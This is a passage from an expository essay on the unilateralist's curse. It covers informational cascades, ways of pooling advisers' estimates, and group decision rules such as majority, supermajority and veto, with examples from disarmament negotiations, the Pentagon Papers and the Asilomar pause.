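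The history of oil auctions fits this explanation. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen and two colleagues, observed that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on leases won at auction. Chen and colleagues report that the engineers blamed the companies for ignoring what winning implied. But in federal auctions, Hendricks and co-authors (2003) found what *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* calls "impressively rational behavior from firms". An oil company bids for many tracts, eventually learns what they contain and loses its own money when it overbids. These conditions help companies learn, and those that never do may not stay in the business.

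Few people in a unilateralist situation have anything like this. A research group may face only one decision about whether to publish a dangerous result. If it wrongly publishes, the harm may take years to appear, and if it wrongly keeps quiet, it may never find out. Such actors are therefore probably more like the construction managers in the laboratory than the oil companies.

Voting experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can reason from a hypothetical case. The best evidence that some can is the jury experiment mentioned earlier, in which Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that many people voted against their own evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that even in that experiment, the theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts.

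Pivotal reasoning requires imagining the case in which one's vote matters and working out what the other votes would reveal in that case. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, separated these two skills. Between 50% and 80% of subjects voted wrongly, depending on the feedback they received. Subjects had much less trouble drawing the right conclusion from votes that had actually happened. Hints and experience did not eliminate the mistakes.

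This is a problem for the question suggested earlier, whether you would still act if everyone else had looked and declined, because answering it means learning from something that hasn't happened. None of these experiments tested that wording, so its benefit is plausible but unproven. A general warning about the curse seems even less promising, because people can accept that groups act too often without seeing what that implies about their own estimate. Showing people others' real decisions, where available, is probably more effective than asking them to imagine those decisions.

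### How far the experiments carry over

The games are good evidence that the curse doesn't require selfishness or confusion about the rules, since the players share a goal and know how reliable their hints are. The scenario studies show that professionally trained people are also susceptible. Neither kind of study can measure how often people wrongly take irreversible steps outside the laboratory.

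People who answer a hypothetical scenario face no consequences if their choice turns out badly. They therefore have less reason to fear blame than they would in their own jobs, and the studies may overstate how reckless they are. People making real decisions also have time to reconsider and to hear objections.

Other differences make the experiments overstate how well people correct for the curse in practice. A real scientist's evidence doesn't come labelled "76% reliable", and they may be overconfident about it. They also have to notice that others could take the same step before they can correct for the curse, whereas participants learn this at the outset from the scenario or the rules.

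The size of the group may matter more than any of this. If only three governments could take some step, the box game suggests that ordinary caution might be about right, particularly if they all understood the danger. If fifty laboratories could use a technique independently, the same caution would be far too weak, and people's behaviour does not suggest that they would notice the difference.

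## Asking others without creating a herd

Consulting others can make a harmful step much less likely. In the standard case (five actors, V* = −1, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1), the risk that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is 58% if each acts alone. If they average their estimates and act together on the result, the risk falls to about 1%.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. The average of five estimates has a standard deviation of 0.45, so it would have to be more than two standard deviations too high to make this initiative look good. The five would also miss an initiative as beneficial as this one is harmful only about 1% of the time. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call fully shared information "ideal, when it is achievable".

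Averaging several people's estimates doesn't cancel the errors they share. The next table gives the chance that the average makes the harmful initiative look good.

| Estimates averaged | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |
| A very large number | practically zero | 8% |

An unlimited number of advisers who share half their error variance give no more information than two advisers whose errors are independent. Someone with time for only one conversation should look for a person who learned about the subject in a different way from their own.

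The 1% figure also requires the five actors to find each other and make one decision. If each actor privately consults one outsider and averages the two estimates, the risk that at least one of the five goes ahead is still about 34%. If each consults four independent outsiders, the risk is about 6%.

### Why people still disagree after talking

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start from the same assumptions (identical priors), update them rationally on whatever evidence each sees, and have common knowledge of their resulting probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

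Suppose two scientists both start out thinking that a publication is equally likely to do good or harm. One then sees three favourable signs and the other sees one unfavourable sign, and each sign is right 75% of the time. The first is now 96% sure that publishing would do good, and the second is 25% sure. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. One favourable sign cancels the unfavourable one, leaving two favourable signs, so both should now be 90% sure. Averaging the two figures would have given them 61%, because it ignores that the first scientist had more evidence.

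Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) studied rational people with independent evidence in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*. They showed that if such people come to agree on a probability, however they conducted the conversation, it is the same one they would hold if everybody had seen all the evidence. Agreement about what to do doesn't guarantee this, because a few people's opinions can dominate the rest. A committee that unanimously favours publication may therefore have pooled very little of what its members know.

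Real discussions seldom meet Aumann's conditions. Bostrom and colleagues question the assumption of identical priors in particular. They add that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to establish what everyone honestly thinks. People may suspect each other of exaggerating or be unable to say where a strong impression came from.

Philosophers have debated how far to move towards a dissenter who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. Their main positions are as follows:

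- On the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to trust their own arithmetic more.
- On the steadfast view, a person who in fact reasoned well may keep their opinion. Otherwise good reasoning would count for no more than bad reasoning once somebody disagreed with it.
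- Thomas Kelly's total evidence view is in between. The other person's opinion is evidence, but so is the original evidence, and how far to move depends on the strength of both.

How people should respond to a disagreement depends on whether they can tell which of them made the mistake. They can add up a restaurant bill again, but they usually can't check the value of an unprecedented initiative that way, and the person who is wrong will feel as confident as the one who is right. That favours giving real weight to the dissenter, at least until somebody finds the error.

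An actor doesn't have to settle this debate to benefit from it. If all five actors in the standard case keep their original estimates after talking, the risk remains 58%. If each moves halfway from their own estimate towards the average of the other four, it falls to about 12%. Actors can therefore get most of the gain by moving a fair distance towards each other, even if they stop well short of agreement.

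### How honest opinions turn into a herd

All these gains depend on people reporting what they themselves think. If they hear each other's answers first, many answers may contain the information of only one or two people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and rationally ignore their own information.

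Their model fits a meeting where people take turns giving their opinion of an initiative. The initiative is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, hears every earlier answer and wants to answer correctly.

1. The first person answers according to her own sign. Suppose it is favourable and she says yes.
2. The second person can infer her sign. If his is favourable too, he says yes. If it is unfavourable, the two signs cancel and he tosses a coin.
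3. If both have said yes, the third person knows that the first sign was favourable and that the second probably was. That outweighs one unfavourable sign, so she says yes whatever she has seen.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third answer and is in the same position as she was. So is everyone after him.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel and the process starts again with the third. After two people, the group has a 59.5% chance of having locked into the right answer, a 19.5% chance of having locked into the wrong one, and a 21% chance of still being undecided. The group eventually settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, however many people follow. A person working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a majority of 15 independent judgments would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

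Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In his version, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which has any value, and some have no information about which one it is. Someone who sees an earlier choice may do best to copy it exactly, because an option close to the right one is worth nothing.

A long run of agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. If fifteen people have said yes in such a meeting, and the first two started the cascade, the chance that they are right is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If all fifteen had said yes independently, the odds would be more than 300,000 to 1.

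A norm of deferring to others makes the problem worse. The next table compares the results of different choices people could make when their own evidence exactly cancels what they have learned from others.

| How people answer | Chance that the group is wrong |
|---|---|
| In turn, deferring to earlier speakers on a tie | 30% |
| In turn, tossing a coin on a tie | 25% |
| In turn, following their own sign on a tie | 16% |
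| Separately, with the majority of 15 deciding | 5% |

In the first row, the whole group repeats the first speaker. The model is symmetrical, so deference leads the group to approve 30% of bad initiatives and reject 30% of good ones. A group that adopted the norm as a safeguard against unilateralists could become reckless whenever the first speaker was enthusiastic.

An expert who speaks first can have the same effect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), shows that one slightly better-informed first speaker is enough to start a cascade immediately. If she is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, they all follow her and the group is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% if there were no expert. A public report only slightly more accurate than each person's own evidence would do similar damage if it came out before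 anyone spoke.

The judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted from most junior to most senior, and according to the survey some courts, such as the US Navy's, still use a similar order. This order helps, but cascades still form quickly unless each later speaker knows more than all the earlier ones combined.

People can form a herd by following others' actions as well as their opinions, but in a unilateralist situation the herd can only form around refusal, because the first actor to go ahead ends the sequence. The 1992 paper gives a similar example, in which a referee learns that two other journals have already rejected a paper. Suppose laboratories decide in turn whether to publish a result, and each knows of the earlier refusals. In the model, once the first two have refused, all the others refuse regardless of their own evidence. A good result stays unpublished about 20% of the time, and adding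 more laboratories beyond the first two doesn't change that rate.

Other people's refusals are weaker evidence against acting when each person knew about the earlier ones. If a laboratory's own evidence favours publishing but it learns that ten others independently refused, it should put the chance that publishing is good at about 0.05%. If the ten refused in sequence, each knowing about the earlier refusals, the chance is about 43%.

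Letting people wait before they commit only partly prevents herding. In *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?*, Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019) model buyers who can buy a product of unknown quality or wait for another turn. If waiting reduces their payoff at all, a cascade becomes almost certain as the number of buyers grows, and few buyers reveal what they know before one starts. The buyers entirely avoid herding towards a bad product only when waiting doesn't reduce their payoff.

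### Herds in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One at a time, participants privately saw a ball drawn from an unknown urn, then publicly guessed the urn. Correct guesses earned money. When the first guesses agreed, later participants often followed them even if their own ball suggested the other urn.

Six people guessed in each sequence, and each ball had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right urn. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later found that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of these sequences, and formed but broke in 27%. Participants whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which fully rational players in the model would never do.

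Goeree and colleagues then ran much longer sequences with students at two Californian universities. The theory predicts that virtually every sequence should end in an unbroken cascade, but only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people did, and 8 of 116 sequences of 40. Cascades kept forming and collapsing. The people who broke them had usually drawn a ball that contradicted the cascade, so their dissent carried information. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas a right cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time.

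So the 1992 model overstates how firmly these students locked into cascades. That is little comfort, for two reasons. The balls in the long sequences were only 56% or 67% accurate, and in a single extra session with 75% accuracy, 28 of 30 cascades never broke. Consultations also tend to be short, and an actor who takes an irreversible step after asking six people gets no benefit from what the twentieth would have said.

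The 2021 survey cites an experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006, *Information Cascades*) as evidence that professionals also follow others' incorrect actions instead of their own information. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the basic result and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded participants for conforming. A junior researcher who expects to suffer for disagreeing is in a similar position.

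Those experiments offered a choice between two answers, but in 2011 Jan Lorenz and co-authors studied numerical estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and had each student answer every question five times. Between rounds, some students saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everybody's estimates. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the range of estimates and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the collective estimate significantly more accurate.

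Later researchers have challenged the most pessimistic reading of this. Simon Farrell replied the same year that social influence had made the individual students more accurate, even though it had not improved the group. In 2017 Joshua Becker and co-authors found that the group's average can also improve when everyone has equal influence, because the people who are furthest off tend to revise the most. When one central person had much more influence, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

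The gain in individual accuracy that Farrell describes helps someone who is able to act alone, because it makes them less likely to act wrongly. But they may mistake the narrower range of opinions after discussion for confirmation. If they use those opinions to estimate the spread of people's errors, they will underestimate it.

Herding can produce arbitrary results. In experiments on cultural markets described in the 2021 survey, people could see which songs earlier listeners had downloaded. When the researchers ran several of these markets separately, the rankings of the same songs had very little in common.

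### How to ask

The actor should collect written judgments before any discussion. Everyone consulted, including the actor, writes down an estimate and the main reasons for it without seeing the others' answers. The actor should not reveal which way they are leaning, because that would influence people the way an expert speaking first does. Once all the answers are in, people discuss them and can revise their estimates. Keeping both versions shows how much of the final agreement existed before the discussion.

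It is better to ask advisers for a probability than for a vote. The 2021 survey shows how adding a third option can make a vote less informative. Suppose that yes counts as 1, no as 0 and undecided as ½, and that each adviser is 70% sure of either yes or no and tries to minimise the squared distance between their answer and the truth. The answer they think more likely has an average squared error of 0.30, while undecided has 0.25. So they all say they are undecided, and the actor learns nothing. A stated probability of 70% or 30% for yes would have revealed what each of them knew.

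People should share their reasons before their verdicts, because someone who hears only the verdicts may not realize that they rest on the same evidence. Suppose five advisers have all read the same study, and each has also run one experiment. The six results have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each adviser averages the study with their own experiment. Averaging their five conclusions gives the study five times the weight of each experiment, and makes a harmful initiative (V* = −1) look good 3.4% of the time. If the advisers instead pool all six results and weight them equally, this happens 0.7% of the time.

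The actor should then count independent sources rather than people. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post critical of the principle of conformity, mentions a technique that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls extremizing, which means being more confident than any single forecaster when forecasters who usually differ come to agree. If two people start at 50% and each become 70% sure for entirely separate reasons, together they justify a probability of about 84%, but only 70% if both were persuaded by the same article.

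Who an actor asks matters as much as how they ask. Suppose a supporter of the project would approve 90% of good initiatives and 70% of bad ones. If an initiative has a 50% chance of being good, her approval raises that chance to only 56%, but her objection lowers it to 25%. An actor should therefore take a supporter's objection seriously and look elsewhere for support. Approval is more informative if the actor includes at least one adviser who has opposed similar steps before, or asks somebody else to choose the advisers.

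Asking until somebody agrees is worse than not asking. An actor who consults five people in turn and goes ahead as soon as one approves is letting the most optimistic of them decide, with the same 58% risk. Telling each new adviser about the earlier refusals would discourage this, but could start a cascade of refusals. Fixing the list of advisers in advance and reading all their answers at the same time avoids both problems.

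Finally, people need to keep what they believe separate from what they do. The comment on the forum post points out that somebody worried about the curse will want to discourage dissent, although a group needs dissent to discover that it is wrong. Its advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A scientist who agrees not to publish should still put on record that she thinks publication would do good, and why. If she stays silent, the next person to consider the question will count her as another opponent of publication.

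The 2021 survey gives some theoretical support for this. In one of the models it reviews, an overconfident person who insists on his own evidence improves the decisions of everyone who chooses after him, because they can see what he knew. A group can get the same benefit without the overconfidence if it doesn't punish people for stating minority opinions.

### When asking would disclose the hazard

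Sometimes an actor can't explain the question without giving away the dangerous information, so consulting others is itself the unilateral act. According to Bostrom et al., the physicist Joseph Rotblat set off Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues that a uranium chain reaction was possible. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb and underestimated how likely the United States was to use one.

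Each confidant improves the decision but may also leak the secret or act on it. The next table shows this trade-off for one person who holds a harmful result (V* = −1), assuming nobody else has it. The holder averages their own estimate with the confidants' estimates, and the errors are independent. The figures are the chance that the result gets out, either through a leak or because the average wrongly favours release.

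| People consulted | Each has a 5% chance of leaking | Each has a 1% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 14% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% |

Judging by these numbers, which are invented, asking one or two discreet people can be well worth it, but consulting widely about a real secret can easily do more harm than good. People usually confide in a close colleague, who is likely to make many of the same mistakes. If half the error variance is shared, consulting one colleague with a 5% chance of leaking gives a risk of about 17%, slightly worse than consulting nobody.

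To reveal less when asking for advice, the holder can describe the kind of result and the possible harm but not the method, although with some discoveries, knowing that something is possible is most of the secret. The holder may also be able to ask someone who already knows, or who could judge the harm but lacks the means to cause it. One adviser can assess the possible benefits and another the risks, so that neither has all the information. This makes the advice somewhat less accurate, because neither can check the other's reasoning.

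It makes sense to consult people in stages, starting with the most trustworthy person and the vaguest useful description, because the holder can tell more people later but can't make anyone forget. The holder can stop once another opinion seems unlikely to change the decision. If even the first conversation looks too dangerous, the holder has to use the correction for people who cannot communicate.

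## Choosing a group decision rule without handing everyone a veto

When people still disagree after comparing their reasons, the outcome depends on both their judgment and the group's decision rule. They can then defer to the group in how they act, which Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference. An actor who still disagrees can keep arguing, but she acts only if the group's rule allows it.

This is hard for someone who is sure that the group is wrong. Suppose five actors, whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, vote on a step that is equally likely to have a true value of −1 or +1. If the vote is three to two against, the chance that the step is good is about 16%. If it is four to one against, the chance is under 1%. A dissenter may have stronger evidence than her vote conveys, but then she should show it to the others before they vote. An exception for members who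 feel certain would bring back the curse, because the most optimistic member is likely to feel certain.

People with different moral theories can accept such a rule. Rule consequentialists, who judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, could treat it as a moral principle in its own right. Others could treat it as a practical guide to promoting the common good.

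### Which rule to defer to

The simplest rule is to let one person decide. In Bostrom and colleagues' deliberately silly version, the tallest person able to take the step follows their own judgment and everyone else stays out. This removes the curse, since the group is no more likely to act than that one person. But it gives no protection if the tallest person is biased, and hardly anyone would agree to it. Choosing the most knowledgeable person makes more sense. If that person's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would wrongly take a harmful step (V* = −1) only about 2% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary member.

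Where suitable laws or customs exist, Bostrom and colleagues recommend following them, partly because people already accept them. This works less well across borders, because if everyone follows their own country's law, the most lenient country decides. With twenty countries, the risk that at least one allows a harmful step (V* = −1) is 97%, the same as for twenty individuals.

Actors without such a law can press for a majority vote and accept the result. The vote in effect follows the median (middle) estimate, so a single extreme estimate can't determine the outcome.

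If a vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and go ahead only if she thinks it would pass. But an actor who thinks a step is good, and knows nothing else about the others' views, should expect most of them to agree, so she would go ahead as before. The imagined vote restrains her only if she has separate evidence that she is more optimistic than the rest, a condition that Bostrom and colleagues also mention. A stricter test, suggested earlier, is to ask whether she would still act if all the others had considered the step and declined.

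### Five actors under different rules

The table gives the chances of both kinds of mistake when each of the five approves any step that looks better than nothing.

| Who must approve | Harmful step taken (V* = −1) | Good step missed (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Any three (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Any four | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |
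| One named member | 16% | 16% |

In the first five rows, the right-hand column has the same values as the left-hand column in reverse order. Demanding unanimity in response to the curse therefore only changes which mistake the group will make. Giving everyone a veto prevents nearly all the harm, but the group then misses 58% of good steps, as with the five reviewers earlier.

Majority rule does much better than either extreme. It also does well when true values vary continuously, as in the earlier example. There, one actor deciding alone achieved 0.28 per initiative, while five actors who vote achieve about 0.35, nearly as much as the 0.36 from pooling all their readings.

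The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in his jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a vote has a correct answer and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 84% of the time, as in the table, a majority of three is right 93% of the time, a majority of five 97% and a majority of eleven 99.6%.

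The theorem also implies that larger majorities do worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five people is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 25%. Voters could be wrong this often about a new technology if their whole profession has learned the same mistaken assumption.

Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit of voting. If half the variance of the five actors' errors is shared, majority rule lets through about 11% of harmful steps instead of 3%. That is still better than the 41% that get through when anyone can act alone, but not much better than the 16% that get through when one member decides.

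Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms and governments. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, ask how an organisation's structure combines these errors. Their 1985 discussion paper of the same name compares two structures. In a "polyarchy", which resembles a market, either of two firms can accept a project, and a project the first firm rejects goes to the other. In a "hierarchy", which resembles a bureaucracy, both a lower and a higher bureau must approve a project.

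If each evaluator accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy is therefore more likely to accept any project, good or bad, by 2p(1 − p). With evaluators like those in the table, the polyarchy accepts 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 71% of good projects and 3% of bad ones. Neither is better in general. With these evaluators, they do equally well if good and bad projects are equally common and the gains and losses are the same size. As the share of good projects rises, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy.

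### How many approvals to require

An organisation need not choose between one approval and everyone's. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals a committee should require. The answer depends on a ratio they call β:

β = (share of bad proposals × harm from a bad one) / (share of good proposals × benefit from a good one)

If β is 1, a group that accepted every proposal without looking at it would break even on average. The higher β is, the more evidence the group needs from the votes before it goes ahead.

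In the five-actor example, a member approves 84% of good steps and 16% of harmful ones. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that the step is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by 5.3. If k of the n members approve, there are 2k − n more approvals than refusals, so the group should go ahead when

5.3^(2k − n) ≥ β, which means k ≥ n/2 + ln β / (2 ln 5.3)

For five members this gives the following rules.

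| β | Approvals to require |
|---|---|
| Below 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.007 to 0.19 | 2 |
| 0.19 to 5.3 | 3 |
| 5.3 to 149 | 4 |
| 149 to about 4,200 | 5 |
| Above about 4,200 | Never go ahead |

If harms and benefits are equally large and 90% of proposals are bad, β is 9 and the group should require four approvals. It should also require four if half the proposals are bad but the harm is 100 times the benefit, which makes β 100. If 90% are bad and the harm is 100 times the benefit, β is 900 and the group should require unanimity. When harms and benefits are equally large, unanimity is the best rule only if more than 99% of proposals are bad, and letting any one member act is best only if fewer than 1% are.

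These figures apply only if members are no better at recognising large harms than small ones. That is plausible if their errors grow with the stakes, but otherwise the group could require fewer approvals.

The formula adds the same number of extra approvals whatever the size of the group. With β at 100, five members should require four approvals (80%), but 25 members should require only 14 (56%). Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that if members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. It also gets closer as the members' judgment improves.

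Shared errors change this a great deal, because a large majority may only reflect a common mistake. If half the error variance is shared and β is 100, even a very large group should go ahead only if about 95% of its members approve. So there is a good case for a large supermajority when the possible harm is much greater than the benefit and the voters have all relied on the same evidence. (The economist Martin Weitzman has proposed a supermajority rule for deciding how far to cool the planet.)

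Members should not also correct their own votes for the curse. In a group of five under majority rule, a member's vote changes the result only if the other four split two to two. Those four opinions then cancel out, so each member can vote for what looks best. If all five instead applied the threshold of 1.13 that suits people acting alone, the group would miss about 60% of good steps.

### Vetoes in disarmament

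The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva shows how long vetoes can hold up a group. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can prevent a decision. It has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s. Members can block a decision without openly objecting. Dalbert's *No action on CD/1952* describes a meeting in June 2013 about a simplified programme of work. No delegation formally opposed the programme, but the president took no action because some members had not yet accepted it.

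The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reported that its 65 members still held 29 formal plenary meetings that year. Five subsidiary bodies also met informally to discuss where members might agree on future work. Other states sent 32 requests to take part, and the members agreed on only half.

In August 2026 the Conference's president, the Pakistani diplomat Tahir Hussain Andrabi, argued that its rules were not to blame for the long impasse. He said that if the passengers on a bus can't agree where to go, the bus isn't at fault. According to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), he recalled that the Conference had negotiated landmark agreements under essentially the same rules.

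He is right that a consensus rule doesn't always produce deadlock, but under such a rule almost any disagreement does, including an honest one. If 65 members all wanted the common good and judged as the actors in the model do, they would unanimously approve a step worth +1 about once in 75,000 attempts, and a step worth +2 only 22% of the time. The members of the real Conference are also protecting national interests, so we can't tell from its record how much of the deadlock comes from honest error.

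Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, allow a rough comparison of voting and consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate an agreement. A month later the same question came before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but not to negotiate a binding treaty. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) says that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

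The comparison isn't perfect, because a committee resolution commits states to much less than a treaty does. A majority also can't make a military power sign a treaty. A military power may take part only because it has a veto, and an agreement without that power might achieve little.

Requiring nearly everyone's agreement, rather than everyone's, would help when there is a single objector. In the table, reducing the requirement from five approvals to four cuts the share of good steps missed from 58% to 18%. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes two conferences reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Russia alone blocked agreement at the first, in 2022, so a lower requirement might have worked there. It probably would not have worked at the next, in May 2026, because several countries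 were prepared to block agreement.

What happens when the group fails to agree also matters a great deal. If states need unanimity to ban a weapon, any state can block the ban, which leaves each free to build the weapon and so keeps the unilateralist situation in place. If they needed unanimity to permit the weapon, a single refusal would stop all of them. Anyone designing a rule should first decide whether members may still act alone when the group disagrees.

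### Who gets a vote

In Bostrom and colleagues' version of majority rule, everyone able to take the step gets a vote. These people are often easy to identify, and they are the ones who have to comply with the decision. Bostrom and colleagues mention several reasons to include other people, or to leave some of these out, but don't settle who should vote.

The electorate should include those who seriously considered acquiring the ability to act and decided against it, because they may have done so thinking the action was harmful. Suppose fifteen laboratories consider a harmful technique (V* = −1), and only those that think it beneficial develop it. There is a 93% chance that at least one does. If the laboratories don't change their minds, a later vote among those able to use the technique will be unanimously in favour, whereas a majority of all fifteen would have approved it only about once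 in 1,100 cases.

The people affected by a step also have a claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three actors able to take a step favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. A vote among the three would approve the step, but it seems wrong to ignore everyone else, even if the three know more about the subject.

A large electorate may also judge better than expected. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. But people who learn about an initiative from the same few news reports are far from independent. One could ask experts to estimate the initiative's effects and let those affected, or their representatives, decide whether the risk is acceptable, though this is harder if the initiative is secret.

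A group choosing a decision rule has to decide whether to include a member who won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a geoengineering project that any of five nations could carry out alone. Four agree to obey a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Including it seems unfair, since only the others are giving up some of their freedom to decide. Excluding it might also encourage nations to comply in future.

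However, excluding the fifth nation doesn't make a harmful project less likely. If that nation favours the project, it will act alone anyway. If it is against, at least three of the other four must be in favour, whether or not they count its vote. With or without its vote, the risk that somebody carries out a project with V* = −1 is about 17%, compared with 3% if all five comply. Persuading the fifth nation to comply, or preventing it from acting alone, therefore matters much more than whether it has a vote.

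### Ellsberg's electorate

The result of a vote can depend heavily on who gets to vote. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, he would presumably have had to keep the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply in their 2013 working paper that the electorate could be wider. The American public and opponents of the Vietnam War around the world might have valued the disclosure most, but they were in no position to make it.

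A wider electorate is reasonable here because the papers concerned a war fought in the public's name and the officials were not a neutral sample of opinion. The government gave access to people it trusted to keep secrets, so someone more inclined to publish might never have received a clearance, much as a laboratory that disapproves of a technique never develops it.

But the public could not have voted on the Pentagon Papers without learning what was in them, so Ellsberg could only have guessed how people would vote. Leakers can easily imagine a public that agrees with them, and they can choose whichever electorate gives the answer they want. The editors of *The Progressive* could have made the same appeal to the public when they published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb.

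A potential leaker can guard against this by choosing an electorate before guessing its opinion, and by asking whether they would accept the same electorate for a leak they opposed. The public has a strong claim to decide whether to release documents that show how its government is conducting a war. It has less need to know how to build a bomb, and publishing the instructions would also endanger people in other countries. So although a wide electorate might have supported Ellsberg, an appeal to the public doesn't justify every leak.

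### Groups that are already powerful

The working paper raises the more general objection that norms that help a group act together may mostly benefit groups that already have too much power. In the example of the mafia cartel, which any boss can destroy by leaving, suppose each of five bosses has an independent 16% chance of deciding to leave. The chance that the cartel breaks up is 58% if each boss is free to go, but 3% if they all stay unless a majority wants to leave.

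The principle of conformity is meant for people acting for the common good, but that is only a partial answer, because an official who covers up a crime may sincerely think that exposure would damage the country.

Bostrom and colleagues again propose widening the group whose opinion counts. This works better with a real vote than an imagined one, since insiders may misjudge what outsiders would want. Another safeguard is to limit what a group's rule covers. A research consortium might reasonably require a majority vote before anyone releases a dangerous organism, but it shouldn't require one before a member resigns or reports a crime to a court. Resigning imposes little risk on outsiders, and reporting a crime lets an independent body judge the group.

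That limit only partly solves the problem. A report to a court can reveal dangerous information, and a group that restrains itself over one hazard may become better at coordinating for selfish purposes. But the limit does require the group to explain why its members should wait for permission, and that explanation is much stronger if waiting protects outsiders than if it protects the group.

### Appeals, expiry dates and lenient bodies

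People are more likely to accept a decision if they can challenge it, but a right of appeal changes the chance of each kind of mistake. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority, and a refused applicant can appeal once to a second, independent panel. The chance that a harmful step goes ahead rises from 3% to about 6%, while the chance of missing a good one falls from 3% to about 0.1%. If opponents can appeal an approval instead, the chance that a harmful step goes ahead falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of missing a good one rises to about 6%. The opponents' right of appeal is therefore more valuable when a step is irreversible and has a large possible downside. A refused applicant could still ask for another hearing by producing new evidence.

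An expiry date keeps a temporary restraint from becoming a permanent veto. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combines DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. If a pause ends at a set date or event, the group has to reconsider the question then, and those who disagree find it easier to wait.

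If a restraint lapses, though, anyone may act, and the risk from five independent actors is back to 58%. It seems better for the expiry date to trigger a new vote, with the restraint staying in force for a short fixed period until the group decides. Frequent votes also raise the risk. If the group made an independent judgment each year, a 3% risk would grow to about 27% over ten years. Members who have learned nothing since the last vote should therefore debate briefly and keep the earlier result.

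An applicant can still look for a lenient body. Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 model includes an organisation in which a rejected project passes from one evaluator to the next until somebody accepts it. With five evaluators, a harmful step has a 58% chance of approval, the same as when an actor asks up to five advisers until one approves. Five independent panels that each decide by majority would reduce this to about 15%, still five times the risk from a single panel. An author who sends a rejected paper to one journal after another has the same advantage.

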